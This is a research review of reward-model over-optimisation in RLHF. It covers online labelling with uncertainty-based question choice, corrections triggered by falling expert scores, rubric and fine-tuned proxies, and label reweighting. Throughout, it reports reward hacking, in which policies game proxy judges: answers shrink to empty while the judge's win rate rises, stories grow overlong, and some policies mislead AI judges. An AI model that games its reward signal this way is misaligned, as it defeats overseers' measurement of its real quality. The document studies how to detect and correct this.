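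All four versions collected labels in batches of 64, with one comparison for each of 64 prompts. The periodic version had a period of 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, so 200,000 labels allow about eight periods:

| Schedule | Labels between updates | Policies whose answers the judge compares, per 200,000 labels | Labels processed if every update refits the reward model from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
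| All labels first | 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 |
| Periodic | 25,600 | 8 | 917,000 |
| Continuous | 64 | 3,125 | 313 million |

Refitting the reward model after every batch would require processing more than 1,500 times as many labels as fitting it once, so the continuous version adjusts the existing models instead.

In each cycle, the current policy generates sixteen answers to each of the 64 prompts, and the judge compares two randomly chosen answers per prompt. After the reward model has learned from these labels, the policy trains on the labelled pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest proxy scores among the sixteen. It then trains on 64 further, unlabelled prompts, using only the reward model's scores. Each label therefore affects the policy's training on many answers that the judge never saw. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly on the comparisons, without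 a reward model. This did somewhat better than collecting all labels first but was not competitive with the version with one.

The comparison favoured the one-off version in one respect. Asghari and colleagues saved its policy every 160 steps and kept the copy with the highest win rate on the test set, so training past its peak did not lower its result. A developer using human labellers would have to pay for extra comparisons to find that copy.

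### Choosing what to ask

The fourth version, which Asghari and colleagues call information-directed exploration, sends the judge the pair of answers whose outcome the reward model is least able to predict because it lacks data, rather than a random pair. It chooses from the 120 possible pairs of sixteen answers.

To measure this, they attached an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, an arrangement known as an epistemic neural network. Each network adds its own adjustment to the score. Part of the adjustment is random and fixed, and part is learned from the labels. For answers like those already labelled, the learned parts tend to cancel the random parts, so the 100 scores are similar. For unfamiliar answers they don't cancel, and the scores spread out.

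For any pair of answers, the ensemble gives 100 estimates of the chance that the first answer wins. The method picks the pair whose estimates have the highest variance. Suppose all 100 estimates are 50% for one pair, while for another pair half are 90% and half are 10%. Both average 50%. The first pair has zero variance because every estimate rates the answers as about equally good, and a label would be little better than a coin flip. The second pair has a variance of 0.16, and a label would show which half of the ensemble is wrong.

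In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is negative or positive. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." A human comparison of the first two would add almost nothing to what the reward model already captures.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had already reported, in *Exploration at Scale using Epistemic Neural Networks*, that choosing questions by uncertainty gave good results with far fewer queries. In their best method, they drew two members of an ensemble at random and requested a comparison of the answers each scored highest.

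### How much comes from frequency

The tenfold saving comes from continuous updating and question choice together. Asghari and colleagues plot win rates for all four versions, and periodic and plain continuous labelling both do much better than labelling in advance. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, The Weekly Salt's newsletter review of the paper, points out that neither matches the fourth version, which adds question choice. More frequent correction therefore helps, but it accounts for only part of the tenfold saving, and the paper gives no separate multiple for it.

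The comparison at 20,000 labels also includes no periodic correction, because the first one comes after 25,600 labels. Until then, the periodic version collects labels on the starting model's answers, just as the one-off version does. By the time the periodic version first changed the policy whose answers were being labelled, the fourth version had already matched the one-off version's result at 200,000 labels.

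The four versions also differ in other ways. The continuous policy trains on four ordered pairs per prompt, chosen from the highest and lowest scores, and gets two updates per batch of labels. The one-off policy trains on two random ordered pairs per prompt and gets one update. Some of the advantage of continuous labelling may come from using the reward model more heavily, which requires no new labels. The fourth version's reward model also has a larger scoring component, with two hidden layers instead of the single linear layer used in the others, so question choice may not explain all of the remaining gap.

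Asghari and colleagues say that the benefit of periodic updating grows as the period shrinks, which is plausible, but they report results for only one period. They cite Bai and colleagues at Anthropic for the benefit of periodic updating, but that team compared policies with and without the later data, not different intervals. The experiment by Asghari and colleagues has no measurements between 64 and 25,600 labels, a factor of 400. Anthropic's weekly updates of about 4,400 labels fall inside that range, as would almost any schedule a developer could run with ordinary labelling contracts.

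A cleaner test would keep the continuous algorithm unchanged but send the judge's choices to the reward model in groups of 640 or 6,400. If the win rate barely changed with groups of 6,400, a developer could get most of the benefit without keeping labellers on call.

With a week's wait per batch, collecting 20,000 labels in 313 batches would take six years. At two minutes per comparison, the labelling itself would take about ten hours with 64 labellers working at once, or about 83 hours with eight. The labellers would have to be ready whenever the policy finished a batch, an arrangement that Ziegler and colleagues found hard to run. But at the contract-based estimate of $8.33 per label, needing 180,000 fewer labels would save about $1.5 million, which would pay for a good deal of engineering.

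### Collapse despite fresh labels

Frequent labels don't make training stable by themselves. Asghari and colleagues found that policies trained with earlier continuous methods improved for a number of batches and then collapsed, even though the reward model kept receiving labels on the policy's latest answers. Their remedy was to add a small positive number to the policy update. This gave better results than keeping a copy of the policy from before the collapse or delaying the collapse with a lower learning rate.

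Let p be the reward model's estimate of the chance that answer Y beats answer Y′. Leaving out the KL penalty, the update changes the policy's parameters by

(p − ½ + ε) × (the direction that makes Y more likely)

The method uses each pair in both orders. If p is 0.8 and ε is zero, the better answer gets a weight of +0.3 and the worse one −0.3. With ε = 0.05 (an invented value), the weights become +0.35 and −0.25. The policy still moves towards the better answer, but training now raises the probability of the policy's own answers slightly more than it lowers it. Asghari and colleagues call ε an affirmative nudge.

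It isn't obvious why such a small term matters. Over a very large random sample of the policy's own answers, the nudge would cancel out, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one, so they can't all rise. Its effect must therefore come from the small number of answers in each update and from how the method selects them. One likely explanation is that when training makes some answers less probable, some of the lost probability may go to text that the policy has never written and the reward model has never scored. The nudge would counteract this by keeping probability on the kind of answers the policy already gives.

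If this is right, the collapse is a separate problem from a stale reward model, and more labels would not fix it. The evidence doesn't settle this, because sixty-four labels may instead be too few to correct the reward model before the policy moves on to another overrated kind of answer, as happened in the toy simulation of Gauthier and colleagues. Testing whether a larger batch of labels delays the collapse when ε is zero would help to decide between the two explanations.

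Fresh labels do not protect against a poor judge. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small policies continuously on comparisons that a reward model labelled during training. In one run with a two-billion-parameter Gemma policy, the average answer shrank from 206 characters at the start to 4 at step 300. By step 500 all sixteen sampled answers were empty, yet the policy's win rate according to the judge had risen above 70%. The labels were always up to date, but they came from a reward model that could itself be over-optimised.

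### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would match, with one million labels, what the one-off version could do with a billion. This thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. For each of the two methods, they fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the win rate would be 50%, and b sets how quickly the share of lost comparisons shrinks as labels accumulate. With b = 0.1, for example, ten times as many labels would cut that share by about a fifth.

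Setting the two curves equal gives the number of labels the one-off version needs to match the new method. The ratio of that number to the new method's label count, n, grows as n to the power (b₁/b₂ − 1), where b₁ and b₂ are the fitted exponents for the new method and the one-off version. For the ratio to rise from about 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b₁ must be about 2.2 times b₂. If it were only 1.8 times b₂, the ratio at a million labels would be about 230. The 1,000-fold gain therefore depends on two fitted exponents, and it implies that the one-off version would need a billion labels, 5,000 times the largest number in the measured comparison.

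The curve also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. Aouad and colleagues found that more labels on a fixed model's answers help only very slowly, which suggests that the one-off version might level off sooner, in which case it might never catch up, however many labels it received. But the new method could level off too, particularly with human labellers, who disagree with one another far more than a single model disagrees with itself. The Weekly Salt similarly considers the gain inside the simulator solid, but says the projection might not hold with real annotators or stronger starting models.

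### Other tests of uncertainty-based choice

Picking informative questions to label doesn't always work better than choosing them at random. Oh and colleagues compared random choice with a selection rule from the active-learning literature, using policies of up to seven billion parameters and three runs per setting. With GPT-5-mini as the judge of harmlessness, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy won 85% of comparisons against its starting model when trained on randomly chosen questions, and 66% when trained on selected ones. For two other small policies, random choice was ahead by 7 and 3 points. With a strong open reward model as the judge, the two methods were within 5 points of each other. Selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random choice.

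The result is stronger evidence against this particular rule than against the method of Asghari and colleagues. The rule first picks the prompts to which the policy gives the most varied answers, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. The model already predicts the outcome of those pairs with confidence, so selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement would often skip them. The policies also learned directly from comparisons, which Asghari and colleagues had found uncompetitive.

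Oh and colleagues suggest that random choice does well because answers from the current policy are informative however the questions are chosen. This would fit the gains from plain continuous labelling. If so, the choice of questions should matter less the more often a developer collects fresh answers, though nobody has tested this by running the same selection rule on several schedules.

Selection did help with policies that were prone to collapse. With random choice, the two-billion-parameter Gemma policy lost an average of 9.6 points on standard ability tests under one judge and 12.4 under another. With selection, it gained 0.1 points under the first judge and lost 0.4 under the second. The random runs varied by 14 to 16 points because some collapsed completely while others went fine. A rule that makes collapse rarer could be worth its cost if a developer can afford only one run.

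Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that uncertainty points to a reward model's mistakes in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. They estimated how far each pair of answers lay from the reward model's training data, and found that the model's accuracy fell as this distance grew. Sending only the uncertain pairs to a slower, stronger language model made the combined system more accurate than sending the same number of pairs chosen at random. The stronger model's verdicts replaced the reward model's scores for those pairs but weren't used to retrain it, so the experiment tests how well uncertainty finds errors, not how much a correction improves later scores.

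A common objection is that uncertainty estimates take too much computation. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) calls them generally prohibitive for large language models, even when they come from epistemic networks. Asghari and colleagues report that their epistemic network adds well under 5% to the reward model's parameters. The extra networks all use the output of one shared large model, so scoring an answer 100 ways doesn't require 100 passes through that model. A more lasting difficulty, also raised in the 2025 paper, is that a policy may give the best answer such a low probability that sampling never produces it. Choosing among sixteen of the policy's own answers can't overcome that, however well the ensemble measures uncertainty.

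### Asking where the policy and reward model disagree

A developer without an ensemble can compare the reward model with the policy instead. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) calls strong disagreement between the two a proxy-policy conflict. For example, the policy may give a high probability to a harmful answer that the reward model scores low, or the reverse. The paper argues that such conflicts often occur where neither model has learned enough, and that humans should label these cases first.

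The policy first generates several answers to each prompt, eight in the main experiments. The method ranks them once by the policy's probabilities and once by proxy score, then compares the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so if the rankings agree on 21 and disagree on 7, tau is 0.5. (The paper calls this measure a distance, but low values mean disagreement.) If tau is below a threshold, the method calculates a conflict score for each answer, and if the average is high enough, it sends the prompt and all its answers for labelling. If there are more conflicts than the budget allows, it sends the strongest first. The developer then fine-tunes the reward model on the new labels, trains the policy against it with PPO, and can repeat the cycle until the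 budget runs out or no strong conflicts remain.

The experiments simulated a biased proxy. For the safety task, Liu and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter policy on seven categories of harm and a 1-billion-parameter reward model on eight, with only one category in common. A larger reward model took the place of people in supplying labels, and also gave the final scores. The experiments used a single round of correction and set no limit on the number of labels, so the results are arranged by how strong a conflict had to be before it was labelled. A higher threshold selects fewer answers. At each threshold, a comparison run used the same number of answers chosen at random:

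| Task | Conflict threshold | Random choice | Conflict-aware choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (lower is better; 3.92 with no correction) | 1.4 | 2.27 | 1.59 |
| | 1.5 | 2.29 | 1.60 |
| | 1.6 | −0.64 | −2.90 |
| Helpfulness (higher is better; −2.32 with no correction) | 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.33 |
| | 1.2 | 0.51 | 2.31 |
| | 1.5 | 1.03 | 3.36 |

Conflict-aware choice gave the best results at every threshold, even when GPT-4o supplied the labels and the larger reward model only gave the final scores. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on using one model for both labelling and scoring. But most of the improvement came from having new labels, however they were chosen. At the highest thresholds, random choice achieved 67% of the total gain on safety and 59% on helpfulness.

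The selected and random runs both did best at the highest threshold, where they used the fewest labels. Because the random runs involved no selection, this result is doubtful evidence for Liu and colleagues' view that a few well-chosen labels can beat a larger number. Something else must have changed with the number of answers, such as how long the models trained on them. The comparisons within each row are therefore more trustworthy than the trend down the table, but they don't show how many labels selection saves.

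Conflict-aware choice has a further limitation when used throughout training, because reinforcement learning makes the policy agree with the proxy. As the KL penalty weakens, the best policy's probabilities depend more on the proxy score, until the policy and the proxy rank answers the same way. A heavily over-optimised policy would then show almost no conflict with its reward model, just when new labels were most needed. The method of Liu and colleagues replaces the policy with the newly trained one after each round, so later rounds are exposed to this problem. Comparing the reward model with the original model would avoid it, but that model's probabilities give little information about answers it would almost never write.

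## Correcting when the expert's score starts to fall

An over-optimised policy tends to agree with its reward model, so a fall in a trusted judge's scores is a better warning sign than disagreement between the policy and the reward model. Ye and Benton rewrote the proxy's prompt when the judge's scores fell, but fine-tuned the proxy on a fixed schedule. Fine-tuning on a schedule gave much better results. The two approaches differed in both method and timing, but most of the improvement probably came from the fine-tuning.

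### Two tasks with a model as the expert

In one setting, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote 1,000-word short stories on suggested topics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert, critiquing each story in detail and then scoring it out of 100. In the other setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 critiqued and scored the plans. No humans judged the stories or plans. The proxy was the same model as the policy, with a grading prompt.

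To measure the possible gain, Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. The average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Their main measure, the performance gap recovered, is the share of that rise achieved by a method using fewer expert scores. A result of 35% on stories therefore means a gain of about 14 points. Longer direct training made the policies collapse into a narrow range of outputs, and Ye and Benton chose by hand when to stop, so the size of the gap depends partly on their judgement.

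Opus 4.5 may be a weak substitute for a human researcher. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Other researchers agreed with the benchmark's choices about 77% of the time, compared with 54% for Opus 4.5 and 56% for Haiku 4.5. With only 92 pairs of proposals, neither model's result is distinguishable from chance. Judging a short proposal isn't the same task as judging a full plan, but the Haiku experiment probably shows how well one model can learn another's taste rather than whether researchers would like the plans better. This limitation matters less for the timing of corrections, since any consistent judge can reveal when a proxy has stopped tracking that judge's preferences.

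### A check every 50 steps

Training against the uncorrected proxy first raised the expert's score and then lowered it, all within a few hundred steps. The main argument for a trigger is that the turning point varied a lot from run to run, so a developer can't find the peak once and reuse it. Even the uncorrected baseline had a trigger. The expert evaluated the policy every 50 to 100 steps, and when the score fell, Ye and Benton stopped training and kept the previous checkpoint. That recovered 8% of the gap on stories and 39% on plans, without any correction.

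The full protocol starts by improving the grading prompt. The expert model reads ten of the policy's outputs, along with its own grades and the proxy's, and writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria with instructions for scoring them. Rubrics written from the same examples vary in quality, so Ye and Benton generated 20 for stories and 10 for plans. They measured how closely each rubric's scores matched the expert's on 800 stories or 960 plans, then averaged the scores from the best three.

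The expert then scores 100 outputs every 50 training steps, as outlined earlier. A drop of a standard deviation or more prompts a correction, in which the expert model writes new rubrics from fresh outputs.

A threshold of one standard deviation is fairly loose. If it refers to the uncertainty in the change between two checks, chance alone triggers a correction at about one check in six when the true score is flat, and a real drop of exactly one standard deviation is missed half the time. A slow decline could also go undetected, because the rule compares each score only with the previous one. Comparing each score with the best earlier one would catch more of these declines without needing extra expert scores.

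The trigger also acts only after some damage, which Ye and Benton, like Wolf and colleagues, found hard to reverse. Their protocol still takes new outputs from the current checkpoint, where the expert's score has already fallen, and continues training from there. Going back one checkpoint first would lose little training, and might matter most for Haiku, which over-optimised more suddenly than Qwen.

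### Most of the budget went on checking and choosing

With rubrics, Ye and Benton recovered up to 35% of the gap on stories over four rounds of correction. This took about 3,000 expert samples, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training on the expert's scores. Writing the rubrics took ten samples a round, or 40 in total, a little over 1% of the 3,000.

Nearly all the remaining samples went to checks and comparing rubrics. Four fresh validation sets of 800 stories each would have taken 3,200 samples, more than the whole budget, so Ye and Benton must have reused some. They stored every expert grading, including those from the checks, and could use them again when comparing new rubrics.

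The imbalance would be just as large for a human expert. In the study by Baig and colleagues, researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or six minutes each. At that rate, and at the $100 an hour assumed earlier for experts, reading the ten plans for a rubric would take an hour and cost $100, checking 100 plans would take ten hours and cost $1,000, and scoring 960 plans to choose between rubrics would take 96 hours and cost $9,600. The true figures would probably be higher, because the plans are at least four times as long as the proposals.

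Checking every 100 steps would halve the cost of the checks, but the policy could run further past its peak before anyone noticed. Cutting the validation set would save more per round but risk picking a worse rubric. The choice of prompt made a difference, since agreement with the expert varied by about 0.1 either way between candidates, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

On plans, rubrics recovered about 35% of the gap over three rounds, with around 30 times fewer expert samples than direct training. The uncorrected proxy recovered 39%. The difference is only 0.7 points of expert score, and each method was run with just one or two random seeds, so it doesn't show that the corrections did harm. But stopping at the right time gained as much as stopping and correcting. Ye and Benton suggest that Haiku, a stronger model than Qwen3-8B, may need explicit grading guidance less.

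### Why later rubrics added little

In both settings, nearly all the benefit came by the end of the first correction. Later rubrics didn't raise the expert's score much further, even though the expert had based them on the policy's latest outputs. Ye and Benton interpret this to mean that once a policy has trained against a proxy, it becomes increasingly difficult to change the proxy's judgement through its prompt. After 350 training steps on stories, the corrected proxies generally agreed with the expert less than the original proxies had at the start.

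The later rubrics also saturated, meaning nearly every story scored close to the maximum. The training algorithm compares each output with others for the same prompt, so it can learn only from differences between scores. If eight stories all score 96 or 97, those differences are mostly noise. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that the more a reward model's scores varied across the starting policy's outputs, the faster both the proxy score and the true score rose early in training.

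The examples used to write the rubric may be part of the problem. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on how accurate the proxy is among the very best answers. Ten random stories from a middling policy may include no excellent ones, so a rubric written from them would offer little guidance on how to tell a good story from an excellent one.

Revising a rubric during training can work, though. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that keeps adjusting the criteria and their weights as the policy trains, and compares it with retraining a policy on the finished rubric alone. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health questions, the baseline scored 8.83, retraining on the final rubric scored 9.04, and the full method scored 13.02. The final rubric alone recovered 5.0% of the gain there and 20.7% on a second medical benchmark. This fits the idea that a rubric has to match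 the mistakes the policy is making at the time. It is unclear why Ye and Benton's later rubrics helped so much less, but a saturated score would hide the benefit of even a well-timed revision.

Choosing the examples by a selection rule instead of at random made no difference. Ye and Benton tested two rules, each applied to a pool of about 100 outputs. The first picked the outputs whose proxy grades varied most across ten gradings. The second picked those where the proxy and the expert disagreed most about how an output compared with others for the same prompt. The second rule doesn't reduce the expert's scoring, because the expert has to score the whole pool first, but it might have found more instructive examples for the rubric.

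Neither rule improved the proxy's agreement with the expert, at the start or after training. Results varied more between two rubrics written from the same ten examples than between the selection rules' averages. With so few examples, luck in writing the rubric mattered more than which outputs it was based on, so generating extra candidate rubrics was a better use of effort than selecting the outputs. This is consistent with the gains from question choice in Asghari and colleagues' experiment, where thousands of selected labels were used directly to train a reward model.

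Putting the expert's gradings into the prompt as worked examples did worse than rubrics. Some of these prompts produced grades that agreed well with the expert's at first, but the policy over-optimised against them sooner. When Ye and Benton gave the proxy separate examples for each story topic, they recovered about 35% of the gap with around 5,000 expert samples. The gains stopped after a couple of rounds, and near step 700 the expert's score fell sharply as the stories became extremely long and switched languages. The same approach brought no improvement on plans.

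### Fixed intervals with a fine-tuned proxy

For their other main method, Ye and Benton trained the proxy to reproduce the expert's complete gradings, including the critique. They collected a large first batch of gradings on the starting policy's outputs. At fixed intervals, they corrected the proxy using new outputs from the current policy, then continued from that policy. The second-to-last column below shows the number of new expert samples divided by the interval, and the last column shows the share of the performance gap recovered.

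| Variant | First batch | Steps between corrections | New samples per correction | New samples per step | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 12.5 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 9 | About 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 3 | About 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 12 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 | 6 | 100% |

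On stories, the heavy variant took about 3 times fewer expert samples than direct training, and reaching the 80% result took up to 20 times fewer. On plans, fine-tuning recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer expert samples. Both results are far better than the 35% from rubrics. The first batch of gradings has to be large, because fine-tuning the story proxy on only a few initially made it agree with the expert less than it had with no training.

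The lighter story variants fell short mainly because training became unstable in later rounds. Ye and Benton kept the training settings the same across variants for a fair comparison, and they think tuning them might prevent the instability. If so, some of the missing 20% might be recovered without more expert samples.

They report that results were generally robust to reasonable interval sizes, and give this as a reason for using a fixed schedule. The variants in the table don't test this claim, because heavy and light differ in the number of samples as well as the interval, and light and ultra-light share an interval. The results show that intervals of 500 or 800 steps worked for stories and 250 for plans, but not how much longer the intervals could have been.

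A further experiment shows that the full gain on stories required at least one correction. Ye and Benton trained a new policy from scratch against the proxy from each successive round. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the one from the first round, which was trained only on the starting policy's outputs, did not. All three agreed with the expert about equally well near the starting policy, but after several hundred steps the later ones agreed better. The later proxies were also trained on more samples, which may account for part of the difference.

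A trigger would not necessarily have saved expert samples here. Checking 100 outputs every 50 steps uses two samples per step, while the whole ultra-light correction schedule uses three. If each correction still used 1,500 samples, adding the checks would reduce the total only if they showed that corrections could be more than 1,500 steps apart, instead of 500. For the heavy variant, the interval would only have to grow from 800 steps to more than about 950, because each correction uses many more samples.

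This calculation leaves out the value of checks as protection against sudden collapse. It also leaves out some checking that a fixed schedule already includes, since the expert grades at least 1,500 new outputs at every correction. If their average score has dropped since the last correction, the developer will see it, though possibly hundreds of steps late. Fixed intervals therefore suit a proxy that stays reliable for a long time, while a fragile proxy needs frequent checks, which use up much of what a cheap correction saves.

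### Critiques made the proxy last longer than scores did

The written critiques mattered a great deal. In another version of the story experiment, Ye and Benton discarded them and trained the proxy to predict only the expert's score, using as many samples as in the heavy variant. The policy over-optimised within 200 steps in every round. Each correction sharply improved the proxy's agreement with the expert on current stories, but the agreement then fell again.

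Correcting more often could address this, but it would require much more grading by the expert. With 10,000 new samples every 200 steps, the expert would grade 50 stories per step. The policy wrote only 64 per step, so the expert might almost as well have graded all of them, which would have made the proxy unnecessary.

A critique carries more information than a score. A score of 62 for a story doesn't show whether the plot or the prose was at fault, and a proxy can fit such scores using any feature that correlates with them, such as length. A proxy that has to reproduce the expert's reasons is less able to rely on such features.

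Ye and Benton also tried using the expert's critique without the score. They had the proxy grade the story with the expert's comments in view, and removed gradings in which it mentioned having seen them. They then trained the proxy to produce the remaining gradings without the comments. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as the version with scores and as much as ultra-light training on the same number of samples. Human experts might therefore be able to write comments without giving scores, which may be harder to give consistently.

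The score-only proxy also produced its number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning before each grade. The reasoning step alone might have made them more robust. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) give some evidence against this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained Qwen3 models to judge pairs of stories, using verdicts from a larger gold model and no critiques. Judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but training against judges that answered immediately produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings.

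With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained by the reasoning judge reached a peak gold rating of 803 on an Elo scale (the kind used in chess), then fell to 501 by step 460. The policy trained by the judge that answered immediately peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, though, and the gold model also answered without reasoning, so it may have favoured judges like itself. Still, if reasoning alone doesn't make a judge more robust, Ye and Benton's proxies more likely lasted because of the content of the expert's critiques.

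*EnGRICH* (2026) identifies a related weakness in training on verdicts. A judge can write a bad critique and still pick the right answer, and training then reinforces the bad critique. *EnGRICH* uses a small set of critiques written by people to train a second model that evaluates the judge's critiques. The resulting judges did consistently better than those from competing methods on seven benchmarks. This is evidence that critiques from people help too, not only those from a model. But the benchmarks test reward models on their own, so they don't show whether such a judge could go longer between corrections.

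### Advantage correlation as a warning

Since checks are costly, it would help to know in advance how long a proxy will last. Ye and Benton derive a measure for this from what one training step does. An output's advantage is its score minus the average score of outputs for the same prompt. A small training step makes an output more or less likely roughly in proportion to its advantage under the proxy:

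change in probability of y ≈ η × (probability of y) × A_proxy(y)

where η is the size of the step. To get the change in the expert's average score, we multiply each change in probability by the expert's score for that output and add them up. For each prompt, the proxy advantages average zero, so subtracting the expert's average from the expert's scores doesn't affect the result. This gives

change in expert's average score ≈ η × average of [A_proxy(y) × A_expert(y)]

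If the proxy and the expert tend to favour the same outputs, the average is positive and the expert's score should rise. Dividing the average for each prompt by the standard deviations of the two advantages, then averaging over prompts, gives the advantage correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

For example, suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four stories. Their proxy advantages are +3, +1, −1 and −3, and the expert scores them 62, 58, 62 and 58, so the expert advantages are +2, −2, +2 and −2. The products of the two advantages are 6, −2, −2 and 6, which average 2, and the correlation between the advantages is 0.45. With η = 0.1, the probabilities move from 25% each to 32.5%, 27.5%, 22.5% and 17.5%. Training on the proxy therefore raises the expert's average from 60 to 60.2, even though the proxy advantage has the wrong sign for the second and third stories.

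*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses a related method, in which policies learn by imitating their own successful attempts. If a proxy decides what counts as a success, the true gain exactly equals the gain from using the real criterion, multiplied by the advantage correlation and by a factor for how strongly the policy's choices affect success under each criterion. When that factor is 1, a correlation of 0.45 gives 45% of the gain from using the real criterion. This formula holds for one update from a given policy and doesn't predict what happens over hundreds of updates.

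In Ye and Benton's experiments, the correlation was useful for choosing between proxies of the same kind. Rubrics that agreed better with the expert at the start usually recovered more of the gap. The correlation also fell during training, and faster for proxies that were easier to over-optimise. But worked examples in the prompt could have a high correlation and still fail sooner than rubrics, so the measure can't rank different kinds of proxy. Raychev and colleagues found something similar for accuracy on a fixed test set. Some partly trained judges produced better policies than their more accurate final versions.

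One serious fault of the correlation as an alarm is that it takes many expert samples to measure. Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 to measure it cleanly. With 100 independent outputs and a true correlation of 0.4, the standard error would be about 0.08, nearly as large as the differences between candidate rubrics. With 1,000, it would be under 0.03. Taking 1,000 expert samples every 50 steps would use 20 per step, more than any of the fine-tuning schedules used for the corrections themselves.

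The other fault is that the correlation can stay positive while the expert's score falls, which sometimes happened in later rounds with rubrics. Ye and Benton compared the predicted changes with the actual ones and found the predictions far too optimistic. The calculation nearly always predicted a rise, even while the score was falling. Near step 560 it did predict a fall, but a much smaller one than occurred.

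They suggest that losses in these tasks are more abrupt than gains. A story improves gradually, but incoherence, invented facts or excessive length can ruin its score at once. The formula treats each step as a small shift among the outputs the policy already produces, so a failure that is still rare in the sample hardly affects the correlation, even if training is about to make it common.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured how long such a forecast stays accurate. They edited a reward model in controlled ways, predicted the effects from how scores varied together on the current policy's outputs, and then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against each version. Two stronger reward models supplied the gold score. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranked the edits almost correctly by their effect on the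 gap between proxy and gold scores (rank correlation 0.94), but by step 200 the order had reversed.

Forecasts of the policy's style lasted longer. After 200 steps, Wang and colleagues could still account for 82% of the change in length and formatting. The order of their real reward-model upgrades also held, so the reversal isn't inevitable. But a correlation measured once, before training, is weak grounds for skipping checks over the next several hundred steps. Steps in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because each of Wang and colleagues' steps used eight times as many outputs as a step in Ye and Benton's work on stories.

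## Corrections that do not come from people

Expert judgements are the main expense of a correction, whether a developer uses them to refit the proxy or to check it. Developers can avoid most of that expense by reweighting the labels they already have, asking another AI model, or measuring an outcome such as whether a program passes its tests. Measured outcomes are the most reliable source where they exist. AI judges can cover far more tasks, but training sometimes produces policies that mislead them. Reweighting adds no new judgements.

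### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat over-optimisation as covariate shift, where a model receives a different mix of inputs from the one it was fitted to, but the right output for each input stays the same. The inputs here are pairs of answers. Training changes which answers the policy writes, but people's preference between two given answers doesn't depend on which policy wrote them.

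In practice, a reward model can't match human judgement exactly, so fitting it means giving up accuracy on some answers to gain accuracy on others. Ordinary fitting favours the starting model's answers, because those are the ones in the data. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is generally the wrong compromise once the policy has changed, even with unlimited labels on the starting model's answers. If the reward model could match human judgement exactly, the change in policy would do no harm, given enough labels.

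Their remedy is to count each label according to how much more often the current policy would produce that pair. For a comparison between answers A and B, the importance weight is

w = (current probability of A × current probability of B) / (starting probability of A × starting probability of B)

A developer can reweight an old label comparing answers A and B by how likely the current policy is to write the two answers, relative to the starting model. The labeller's choice cancels out of this ratio, so the developer can calculate it from the two models without asking anyone. If the current policy is six times as likely as the starting model to write A, and half as likely to write B, the label counts three times. When a policy's answers have grown longer, labels on the longest old answers count most.

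Large weights make the fit unreliable, because a few labels then dominate it. The paper's error bound is multiplied by W, the largest weight. The bound otherwise shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so offsetting a tenfold increase in W takes about 100 times as many labels.

The weight W also grows very quickly. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, the amount Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful continuations, a typical answer from the current policy is about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the starting model. For a pair of such answers, the weight is about 485 million. Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 labelled pairs, so a set of that size would probably not contain a single pair typical of the current policy. The weights are always defined, because language models give every possible text some probability, but if nobody compared two overlong answers,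 reweighting the other labels cannot show which one people would choose.

### What reweighting achieved

The experiments used a reward model with 8 billion parameters in place of people to label the data and judge the results. The policy trained in stages of 100,000 answers, and before each new stage Ackermann and colleagues refitted the reward model used in training to the same labels, weighted differently. On Reddit summaries, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summary 73.6% of the time after three stages, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO (averages of three runs). The gains on chatbot instructions were smaller, in one case from 66.1% to 69.5%. Two refits lengthened training from 549 to 653 minutes on eight processors, and the extra time costs about $28 at the $2 per processor-hour assumed earlier.

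Much of the improvement probably came from a change to the KL penalty rather than from the weights. The method measures the policy's distance from the previous stage's policy instead of from the starting model, which lets the policy move further from the starting model. In a separate single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% with the old reward model. The full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. That leaves one to four points for the refitted reward model, and the three-run results varied by two or three points from run to run.

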